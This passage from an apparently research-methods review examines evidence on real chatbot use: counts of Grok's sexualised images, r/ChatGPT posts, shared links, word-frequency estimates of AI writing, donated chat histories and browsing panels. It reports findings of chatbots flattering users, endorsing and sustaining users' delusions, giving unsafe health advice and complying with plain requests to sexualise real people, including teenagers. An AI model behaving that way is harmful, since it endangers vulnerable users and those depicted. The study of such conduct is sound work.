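The larger share has a 95% sampling margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or 0.66 percentage points, about 30,000 images. The Center drew single images at random from the whole set, so the margin holds even though some users made far more images than others. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users and were not a random draw from a known total. The report does not generalize beyond its own collection and gives no overall number.

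Labelling errors matter much more than sampling error here. The Center gives its tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines two kinds of mistake, images that the tool wrongly calls sexualised (false positives) and sexualised images that it misses (false negatives):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

If false positives and misses are equally common, they cancel out and the total is right. If every mistake is a false positive, an F1 of 95% means that about 11,760 of the 20,000 images were sexualised, and the total falls to 2.7 million. If every mistake is a miss, about 14,360 were sexualised, and the total rises to 3.3 million. Labelling errors could therefore shift the result by 300,000 images in either direction, ten times as much as random sampling could, even if the tool did as well on these images as in its test. The published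 total of 3,002,712 is far too precise, but "about three million" is a fair summary.

The estimate for children is less certain in relative terms, because it depends on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. People checked by hand that the person in each flagged image was clearly under 18. This removed false positives but could not recover images the software missed. Bouchaud had Gemini estimate ages, then checked by hand the 2% of images that seemed to show someone 18 or younger. Thirty of the 20,000 images showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That rate is less than a third of the Center's, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Bouchaud used a narrower definition, and most of the 20,000 images came from before the surge.

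None of this shows how many images Grok made without the consent of the person shown. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether an image was an edited photo of a stranger, showed an invented person, or came from an original that was already sexualised. News reports often omit this limitation. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) refers to "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images", although the Center did not measure consent.

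The public requests provide some evidence on consent. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95.3% were replies, nearly all under somebody else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 asked for an image, and those requests often included words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini". But the 95.3% covers every mention of Grok, including ordinary questions, so multiplying it by three million would not give the number of victims.

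The finding that 83% of the people requesting images were men has a similar weakness. It is based only on the 30.2% of profile pictures that contained a face. A check using first names gave almost the same result, but only 27% of the names were usable. Users who hide both their face and name may also differ from those who do not.

Repeated scraping can also show whether a fix worked. X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 and announced further restrictions the following week. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the first restriction and made virtually all of them afterwards. The fall in minimal-attire images is too large to be a labelling error. However, the restrictions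 did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, and outsiders could not tell how many of X's users moved there.

### The company's response

X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times. When it announced the restrictions on X, the company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk wrote on January 14 that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, and added "Literally zero", according to Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). His claim is compatible with the Center's count, because the Center's definition included children in swimwear and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material.

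On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material had no place on X or in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. In a passage that Harrison Dupré quotes, it added that those who tried to generate the images had broken its terms by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten its safeguards.

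Researchers can use the public record to test the claim about circumvention. AI Forensics says users did not need to get around anything, and Bouchaud found that Grok had complied with plainly worded requests to put teenagers in bikinis. These examples prove that simple requests sometimes worked. To find out how often, researchers would have to take a random sample of the images, trace each to the request that produced it and count the requests that contain a trick. The three groups published no such count. Such a count would also cover only X, whereas the company's statement refers to explicit images made with Grok Imagine, its image generator, which people also use in private.

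### What forum posts reveal about ChatGPT's users

People who write about a chatbot on a forum often explain why they used it and how they felt afterwards, which telemetry does not record. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. The analysis excluded deleted posts and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

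The team used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks each text down into a few recurring features, to find themes without choosing them in advance. It found 128, and the team dropped 42 that were generic, very rare, or about image generation and product releases. A language model then labelled every post for the remaining 86, and the team tracked each theme's share of posts over time.

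Among posts asking for help, the share asking for guidance or how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share reporting that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had become an ordinary product, which people mention mainly when it fails or surprises them.

Posts about emotional use moved in the opposite direction. The team found 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support and 2,926 about attachment or companionship, with only 364 in both groups. Both themes began to rise around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that many users found warmer than its predecessors. The paper also proposes PuLSE, a monitoring method that tracks a theme's daily frequency and raises an alert when it grows more than chance would explain. On the historical data, PuLSE could have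 detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024. Public debate about GPT-4o's behaviour began in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users.

The date of May 13 is approximate. To look for turning points, the team fitted each theme's history with straight lines that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. A bend at GPT-4o's release fits better than one at another of those releases, but the real change may have come some weeks earlier or later. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim and point out that other features arrived at about the same time, including ChatGPT's memory in April 2024.

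A topic's share of posts can also rise without any increase in the number of posts about it. If a forum has 100 posts a day, two of them about emotional support, and 40 routine questions disappear because people have learned the product, the share about emotional support rises from 2% to 3.3% even though nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT for support. Routine questions did decline on r/ChatGPT. But a gradual decline would not by itself produce the sharp bend in that share in mid-2024, so the bend is better evidence of a change in emotional use than the overall rise is.

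The study can show that an experience exists among users who never post, and roughly when it became more common, but not how common it is. Dai and colleagues treat the posts as a record of what users find worth posting about, and acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. The resulting distortion can be large. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the new model (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, while OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues.

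Suppose, for illustration, that the emotionally engaged were also 1.9% of users. To make up 30.5% of the complaints, each of them would have to be about 23 times as likely as any other user to post one:

(0.305 / 0.695) / (0.019 / 0.981) ≈ 23.

Dai and colleagues take the discrepancy as some evidence of how much the change mattered to these people. This is plausible because someone who has lost a companion has more to complain about than someone who got a different spreadsheet formula. But people who form attachments to a chatbot may also spend more time on a forum about it, and researchers can't separate the two explanations using the posts alone. This kind of monitoring system is useful for alerting researchers to issues to ask about in a representative survey.

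### Shared conversation links

Shared links let researchers read a conversation's prompts and replies directly, instead of relying on one person's account in a forum post. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, gathered from public links. In November 2025 the Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations whose links the Internet Archive had preserved. The Post found that people discussed their emotions in about one in ten.

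That is several times the 1.9% in OpenAI's study. But one figure is a share of conversations and the other a share of messages, and a single emotional exchange can be enough for a long conversation to be counted as emotional. People are also selective about what they share, and seldom share a request to shorten an email. Shared links are therefore a poor basis for estimating percentages of all use, but they are a good source of realistic prompts and of behaviour that appears late in long conversations, which single-prompt audits miss.

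The privacy objection became prominent in July 2025, when Fast Company reported that a Google search could bring up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health, relationships and other private matters. The users had ticked a box that made the chat "discoverable". OpenAI removed the option within days, saying that people could too easily share things by accident, and worked to get the pages out of search results. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Those users had pressed a share button that didn't warn them their chats could appear in search results.

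Someone who sends a link to a friend does not expect a stranger to download the page along with 100,000 others, and many users had evidently not understood the box they ticked. This weakens the argument that researchers may use the pages because they were public and users had created the links themselves. Removing account names does not make the conversations anonymous, because people put identifying details in the text. The Washington Post's collection contained more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers.

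Archived copies also survive after a user deletes the original, so a person who discovers the mistake can't fully undo it. This makes computing totals from an existing archive much easier to justify than republishing the transcripts. Researchers who republish them can remove links that users have since deleted, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

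Most people who use a chatbot to write a complaint or a job advert leave no link to the conversation. Researchers can try to recognise AI-written text, but software that judges single documents makes mistakes, which they then have to correct for. For many purposes, they only need to know what share of a large body of text came from AI, and they can estimate that from word frequencies alone.

Language models use some words much more often than people do. "Delve" became the best-known example. Let α be the share of documents that AI wrote. The frequency of such a word in the whole collection is then a weighted average:

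observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency.

Rearranged, this gives

α = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (AI frequency − human frequency).

The human frequency comes from similar documents written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For the AI frequency, researchers have a model write documents of the same kind. Suppose a word appears in 2% of the older complaints to a regulator, in 12% of complaints written by a model and in 4% of this year's complaints. Then the estimated share of this year's complaints written by AI is α = (4 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 20%. As a check, in 1,000 complaints the word would appear in 16 of the 800 human ones (2%) and 24 of the 200 AI ones (12%), for a total of 40, or 4%.

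Nobody can tell from this calculation which complaints belong to the 200. A complaint that contains the word has a 60% chance of coming from AI (24 of 40), which is far too uncertain to accuse anyone. The estimate for the whole collection can still be precise. With 10,000 complaints, the margin of error on the observed 4% is about 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by the 10-point difference between AI and human text gives a margin of about 4 points on α, which falls to 0.4 points with a million complaints.

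The result is much more sensitive to the human frequency. If people have started using the word more often, and it now appears in 3% of the complaints they write themselves, the same 4% gives α = (4 − 3) / (12 − 3), or 11%. Changing the assumption by one percentage point nearly halves the estimate, and collecting more complaints would not reveal the error.

The formula also treats every document as wholly human or wholly AI, but many people write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. If light editing raises the word's frequency only to 5%, an observed 4% could mean that a chatbot edited two thirds of the complaints, since (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) is 67%. Published estimates are therefore best read as the amount of AI-like text, not the number of people who used AI.

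### Results for complaints, press releases and abstracts

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four kinds of text in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They used the frequencies of many words, so that the result didn't depend on any single fashionable word, and looked for the α that made the observed text most probable. They also tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions.

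| Text, January 2022 to September 2024 | Number of documents | Estimated AI share by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints about US financial companies | 687,241 | About 18% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | Up to 24% |
| Job adverts | 304 million | Just under 10% at small firms |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | About 14% |

In all four, the share rose sharply some months after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. People sent or published all of these texts, a step that telemetry does not record. The estimates do not show whether AI helped the people who complained. To find out, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of complaints written with and without AI.

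Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) chose a more cautious method for *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They did without any AI-written reference text. From more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, they projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, and measured the excess. The link with the formula above is

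observed frequency − human frequency = α × (AI frequency − human frequency).

The bracket on the right can't exceed 1, so α is at least as large as the excess. This bound is weak for a single word. In the complaints example, the excess is 2 percentage points, while α is 20%. The bound tightens when researchers count the abstracts that contain at least one word from a list. If 10% of human abstracts and 70% of AI abstracts contain a listed word, and α is 20%, then 22% of the observed abstracts contain one, an excess of 12 points.

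With this method, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and on up to 40% in some combinations of country, field and journal. They found that the Covid-19 pandemic had also brought a surge of new words, but these were mostly nouns for the subject matter, such as the disease and its treatment. The 2024 surge consisted mostly of verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, which is hard to explain by a change in what scientists were studying.

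Published code also shows traces of AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions that US developers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. The researchers trained a classifier to judge each function separately, so their result depends on the classifier's error rates rather than on a mixture formula.

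### When models and people change their vocabulary

These methods assume that researchers know how people and models write, but both are changing. A new model may overuse different words. Suppose AI still writes 20% of complaints, but the newest models use the marked word in only 6% of theirs, down from 12%. The observed frequency drops to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. A researcher who still assumes 12% will calculate an α of 8% and report that AI use has fallen by more than half, when it has not changed.

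This makes the plateau that Liang and colleagues found hard to interpret. People may have stopped adopting AI for these kinds of writing in 2024, or AI text may have become harder to recognise. Researchers can reduce the problem by generating new reference text for each period with the models then in use. They still have to guess which models people used and what instructions they gave, and asking for a plain style, for example, changes the words a model produces.

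Writers also react to the research. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts no attention, kept rising. Authors were probably still using chatbots, and either they had learned which words to delete or the models had changed. Estimates of AI use that rely on well-known signs such as "delve" will therefore drift downwards, and words that nobody associates with AI are more reliable.

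People who pick up a chatbot's vocabulary push the estimate in the opposite direction. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined recordings of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used "delve" and several other words that ChatGPT favours more often after its release. Speakers can read from AI-written scripts, so some of the rise may still be machine text. If the rest is people's own speech, the human frequency of these words has risen, as in the complaints example, where a rise from 2% to 3% cut α from 20% to 11%.

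Copying also undermines the lower bound of Kobak and colleagues. If a scientist picked up a word from ChatGPT and used it in an abstract, their projection from earlier years would count the word as a sign that ChatGPT had edited the abstract. Copying can hardly account for most of the excess in 2024, soon after the words first surged, but the objection becomes stronger with each year that people read AI text.

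Researchers can test the model of two fixed vocabularies by calculating α separately from several lists of words. If the model is right, the estimates should agree to within sampling error. If well-known AI words give 8% and obscure ones 25%, at least one of the assumed frequencies is wrong, and averaging the two estimates would hide the error. Agreement is weaker evidence about the model, since people may copy all the words from AI at a similar rate. A better check is to use new text that people are known to have written without AI, such as essays from supervised exams, which gives a current human frequency for at least one group of writers.

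## Donated conversation histories

People who share a chat link or post about a chatbot choose what others see. Researchers can avoid much of that selection by asking users for their whole chat history. In data donation, users obtain their own records from the company and give them to researchers, who never have to deal with the company. The files show what people typed, what the chatbot replied and how both changed over the years, but they come only from people willing to share them.

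### From export file to dataset

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to collect conversation histories. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and told them how to request their files. Half of the donors lived in the US, where the GDPR does not normally apply, so those donors relied on OpenAI offering the export there too.

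The file contains the user's saved conversations, with the time of each message and the model that answered. It also holds the user's name, email address and phone number, a list of shared chats, ratings of replies, and files such as PDFs and images. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the profile details. They paid $5 for the conversations, which were required, up to $5 more for the other parts, and $2 for a survey. Some projects offer donors something besides money. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that shows people an analysis of their own use of ChatGPT or Claude, and reports on data from 52 donors.

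Ideally, names never reach the researchers' servers. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. Donors exported their histories with ChatGPT's export button, and a script in their browsers deleted the account profile, names and email addresses before the upload. The script could not reliably remove descriptions of workplaces, life events or other people, and a few such details can identify someone. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied what a reader can still infer about donors from such files.

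Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish labels for each conversation but not the text. Academics can apply to read part of the text if they agree not to identify anyone. Karnam and colleagues will delete their data within three years of finishing the project. Donors have to know about these arrangements before they consent. In the four-country study, donors also confirmed that the account was their own, and they could withdraw later.

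Researchers survey donors for information missing from the file, such as age and gender. A language model then labels the conversations, and people check a sample of its labels. Karnam and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4o so that no additional company would see the chats. Two of them labelled 50 conversations by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o matched these labels 70% of the time on topics and 79% of the time on whether a message contained personal data.

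### How donated histories differ from WildChat

WildChat, the public collection on which the groups in Anthropic's pilot tested their questions, comes from a chatbot that researchers set up to offer free access to OpenAI's models. Users knew that the researchers would record and share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues compared WildChat with InVivoGPT, their own collection of donated conversations.

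| | WildChat, all users | WildChat, 300 frequent users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2.6 million | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 4.7 million | 125,000 | 138,000 |
| Exchanges (a prompt and its reply) | 7.8 million | 328,000 | 826,000 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity, in days | 2 | 333 | 714 |

Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Just 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum that Karnam and colleagues set for their donors. The middle column shows a random sample of 300 of these users. Even these frequent users had much shorter conversations than the donors.

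Karnam and colleagues argue that people behave differently when they know somebody is recording them, whereas donors wrote most of their messages before anyone asked for them. That may explain part of the gap. The products also differ, since people have more reason to return to an app they use every day than to a free research site. WildChat remains useful because anyone can read it, but it is a poor substitute for a donated history when studying how one person's use develops over years.

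### Changes over three years

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, InVivoGPT's donors increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share who did so at least once a month rose from about 40% at the release to nearly 70% by mid-2025. ChatGPT also more often suggested how to continue a conversation, and the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Posts about emotional support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum began to increase around May 2024. The donors, who were Prolific workers, and the Reddit posters are unusual in different ways, so their agreement makes a real change in mid-2024 more likely.

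Some of the labels are broader than their names suggest. GPT-4o labeled 22.5% of the donors' messages as treating the chatbot like a person, but in 72% of those messages the signs of this included words such as "you" or "your".

A trend across all donors can also arise because different people were using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2025. To exclude this effect, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 donors with the same donors' last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of these donors.

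However, both studies recruited people who were still using ChatGPT, so anyone who tried it in 2023 and gave up is missing. The histories show how use developed only among those who stayed, and so do not show whether the typical person who started in 2023 came to rely on it more.

### Four countries and OpenAI's categories

Personal matters made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each of the four countries. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth. The most common topic was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and health in India and Brazil. OpenAI's published categories are too broad to show these differences, because a question about symptoms and one about religious practice both count as "practical guidance".

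Earning money online was among the five most common topics in India and Pakistan. The donors were recruited through Clickworker, which is itself a way to earn money online, so this may reflect the recruitment more than either country. Few of the donors had office jobs, which probably lowered the share of conversations about work. The sample is better suited to showing that a use exists, and is common among young, digitally skilled people, than to ranking countries. It is also small for comparing men with women or young with old. Of 21 such differences that were statistically significant when tested individually, only four remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

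Donated chats also let outsiders apply OpenAI's categories to real ChatGPT conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified their donated chats using OpenAI's published instructions and a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and found a mix of topics close to OpenAI's global figures.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then compared other labels with one author's reading of 194 conversations. The labels for work, coursework and personal use, which follow a scheme of Anthropic's, matched that reading 88% of the time. The labels for asking, doing and expressing, which follow a scheme of OpenAI's, were less accurate. The model found 78% of the conversations that belonged under "expressing", but only 35% of those it put there belonged. It placed about a fifth of recent conversations in this category, but with those error rates the true share would be nearer 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78). The 13.7-point rise depends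 on the same label and is probably too large as well. These are not OpenAI's own error rates, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had changed its definition of "expressing" slightly, but they suggest that figures on emotional use are less reliable than figures on homework.

Donated chats show much more role play than company figures do. Karnam and colleagues found that role play made up 6.4% of conversations, whereas OpenAI's 2025 study put games and role play at 0.4%. A few enthusiasts among the 300 heavy users who donated chats could account for most of the difference, so it does not prove OpenAI's figure wrong.

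### Health advice and what the user said before

A whole history also lets researchers judge a reply in light of what the user revealed earlier, which they can't do with a scripted account because it has no real past. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score the replies in the same donors' 15,555 health conversations for safety from 1 to 7. They called a conversation high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower, and between 21% and 26% of health conversations in each country were high-risk.

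For 5,657 of the conversations, Gemini rescored the replies using a profile of the illnesses, habits and worries the user had mentioned in earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The rise was largest for fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe. Heavy lifting, for example, is harmless for most people but can injure someone who has had surgery.

No clinician scored the replies. One author read 400 of the conversations and found a specific fault in each of the 128 that Gemini had flagged. This supports the flags but does not show whether Gemini missed other dangerous replies. Gemini may also judge any reply more harshly after reading a list of illnesses. Researchers could test for this by giving Gemini another donor's profile and seeing how far the scores fall. Some of the chats also predate ChatGPT's memory feature, so ChatGPT may not have had access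 to what the user had said months earlier.

The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. A single bad reply flags the whole conversation, so longer conversations could explain part of that rise. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT has given real people advice that looks unsafe, and that tests with isolated questions miss some of it. It does not show how many people followed the advice or were harmed.

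### Chats with AI companions

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used one such service, Character.AI. Of these, 237 accepted another $20 each to install a browser extension and donate chats they chose, 464,687 messages in all.

Only 12% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 93% of donors shared at least one chat that a model classed as companionship. Donors shared about 20 chats each, so one is a low threshold, but the gap still shows that a survey question with a single answer misses much of this use. People who named companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being. They were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether unhappiness led people to the chatbot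 or the chatbot made them unhappier.

Letting donors choose which chats to share probably brings in more people, but it makes any percentage hard to interpret. For example, romantic role play appeared in 68% of the donated chats. The true share is higher if donors held back embarrassing chats, but it may be lower if they picked the chats that meant most to them.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, and kept 145 after excluding very short ones and role play unconnected to the user's real life. When users expressed distress, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response. The transcripts do not include the instructions that define each character, so this difference may come from the characters people chose rather than the companies' models.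 The model used to label the transcripts found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot disagreed, set a limit or referred the user to other help, so low counts of such replies are partly due to labelling error.

### Nineteen people with delusions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people, whom they recruited because of bad experiences with chatbots. Some were members of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others were referred by contacts in the media. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made a great scientific discovery. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

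The team wanted to know whether the chatbots had influenced the users or had only echoed them. An experiment would be unethical, so they tested whether a chatbot's earlier messages helped to predict a user's next delusional message after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The chatbot's messages did help, by a wide margin. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but about 95% of that effect was gone two replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but faded more slowly. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones lasted longest, taking about two and a half replies to halve, so a chatbot that had endorsed a belief tended to keep endorsing it.

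Mehta and colleagues note that prediction does not prove influence. Labelling errors make influence even harder to establish. A third of the user messages that the model labelled delusional were not delusional, according to most of the human raters. A chatbot's reply reflects everything the user wrote, so it may reveal a delusion that the label on the user's message missed. The reply would then help to predict the next message even if it had no effect on the user.

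The logs show in detail how such conversations run, but not how common they are, because everyone in the sample was included because of a bad outcome. More messages from the same 19 people would not change that. To learn which features of a conversation are dangerous, researchers would also need logs from people who had long, strange conversations with a chatbot and came to no harm.

### Who donates

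Many people agree to donate their data and then don't. When researchers asked more than 900 German Facebook users for their data, around 80% were willing, but only about a third of them managed to donate it. People who trusted researchers were more likely to donate, and the wording of the request made no difference. Donors used Facebook about as often as non-donors.

*Opting in but not Donating?* separates agreeing to donate data from completing the donation in a study of Google searches during the 2025 German federal election. Younger people were more likely both to agree and to finish. Naming Google in the invitation affected how many people agreed but not how many finished. Green voters were more willing to donate than others, and both Green voters and voters of the liberal FDP were more likely to complete the donation.

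*How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by the communication researcher Ernesto de León, who compared donors with people he already had survey data on. His team invited about 4,600 members of a randomly drawn Dutch panel, and 500 donated. These donors were older, better educated and more skilled with computers, trusted science more and leaned less to the left. The German election donors had been younger and disproportionately Green. Researchers therefore can't use the donor profile from one study to correct another.

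De León also checked whether relationships between variables were the same among donors as in the full panel. Most were similar, though some changed direction. Donated data are thus safer for comparing groups than for estimating totals. For example, donors may look up health questions more often than other people, while the gap between older and younger donors may still match the gap in the population. His test covered search engines, social media and online news, and the results may differ for chatbots because the chats are more intimate.

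In the companion study, donors had used Character.AI for longer, told it more about themselves and were more often single, while intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. Treating the donors as typical would therefore make companion users seem unhappier than they are. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for this. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of ordinary ChatGPT users, in which 767 of the 2,884 who were eligible donated their histories.

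### What the file leaves out

Exports normally omit chats that the user has deleted or held in a temporary mode that does not save them. People have most reason to delete the chats that researchers of health or emotional dependence most want to see, and they can do so after hearing about the study. A survey can ask donors how often they delete chats or use the temporary mode. Researchers could also collect each donor's export twice, a few months apart, and count the conversations missing from the second copy. This would show how much people delete, but it would not reveal the chats that appear in neither copy.

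Most donation studies cover one product. Of the 408 donors whose records Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 76.5% also used other AI services. In a ChatGPT export, someone who takes private matters to a different chatbot looks the same as someone who never discusses them with AI. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans, collected by a company that pays people to share data, but only about 4% of the conversations about finance and 3% of those about health came from Gemini. Zaman and Garimella obtained Google search and YouTube histories from 212 Indian ChatGPT users, which could show whether people have moved their questions from search to the chatbot. Use of AI built into messaging apps and search pages does not appear in a ChatGPT export.

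Minors are mostly absent from donated histories, although Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Researchers usually need a parent's permission to study minors, and a teenager may not want a parent to know that the chats exist. Long histories partly solve this, since a 19-year-old who donates three years of conversations includes some from the age of 16. The donor can consent as an adult, but the earlier chats show how teenagers used older models.

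The files also contain information about people who never agreed to share it. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. A donor who agrees to share their worries about a sister's illness also lets strangers read about her illness without her consent. Deleting her name does little to protect her if the researchers know who the donor is.

### The proposal for a donation button

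In late 2023, researchers at New York University proposed in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press, that AI companies make it easy for users to donate their chats. They argued that every extra step in donating makes the sample less representative, that browser extensions can hardly capture what people do on their phones, and that collecting data without the company's agreement exposes researchers to legal threats. They thought companies would benefit too, because public debate would otherwise rest on tests designed to make chatbots fail.

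Three years later, the donation studies described here still had no such button. Donors had to install an extension, go through a data company, or request a file, download it and upload it again. Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders answers about Claude conversations, but the company selected the conversations and users did not volunteer them. The technical obstacle is small. In a Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), the donation request appeared inside a test chatbot, where people could choose how researchers would use their anonymised questions before accepting or declining.

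A donation button would help most with people who agree to donate and then get stuck, as the German Facebook users did. It would do little about people who refuse, or about the privacy of third parties. OpenAI's terms make the user the owner of the chatbot's output, but they don't settle whether relatives described in it have a say. The proposal cited those terms as the reason chats raise no third-party privacy problem. A company that runs the button could also learn who donates, decide what the file includes and remove the button if a study embarrassed it. Users in the EU would still have the right to a copy of their data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which the company can't withdraw.

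## Usage records from panels, customers, public bodies and courts

Users can donate only what the deploying company lets them export, but other organisations also hold records of AI use. Market-research firms log the pages people open, intermediaries log the prompts that pass through their systems, employers can often read what their staff type, and courts can order a company to produce conversations. Most of these holders keep the records for business or legal reasons, so the people recorded are rarely a representative sample of the public.

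### What browsing panels record

A browsing panel is a group of people recruited to let a firm record their web or app use. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* describes the polling company Ipsos's panel, whose members install a tracking app on a phone, tablet or computer. Pew, a US research organisation, received a log of the web addresses each person visited, with the device, time and length of each visit.

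Researchers can learn more from such a log about search engine use than about chatbot use. Google puts the search terms in the address of the results page, so the log shows what people searched for. The address of a chatbot conversation usually contains only an identifier, and opening the page requires the user's login, so researchers can see that someone spent 12 minutes on ChatGPT but not what they asked.

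Researchers can guess what people use a chatbot for from the pages they visit before and after. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used records from more than 200,000 US households in a panel run by the measurement company Comscore. It compared 30-minute stretches of browsing around each use of ChatGPT with the browsing of similar households that never used it. People mostly used ChatGPT during browsing related to education, job searches and research rather than leisure. This method is a reasonable guide to typical use, but it can't distinguish a student who asks ChatGPT about an essay from one who asks about a relationship while working on the essay.

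Blank and colleagues had no data from mobile devices. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) also used Comscore's desktop records, in which 4.6% of active households visited ChatGPT in October 2024. In surveys from August and November of that year, 33.7% of Americans said they had used generative AI outside work. The Comscore figure covers only one product in one month, but the lack of data from phones and tablets probably explains part of the gap.

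Panels also lose people at each stage of recruitment. Pew started with 1,254 people who had answered a survey in November 2023. By March 2025, some had left the panel and others had not agreed to share their individual records, leaving 900 who had been active that month. Pew weighted this group to match the US population, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as how comfortable people are with being tracked.

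### Clicks on Google pages with an AI summary

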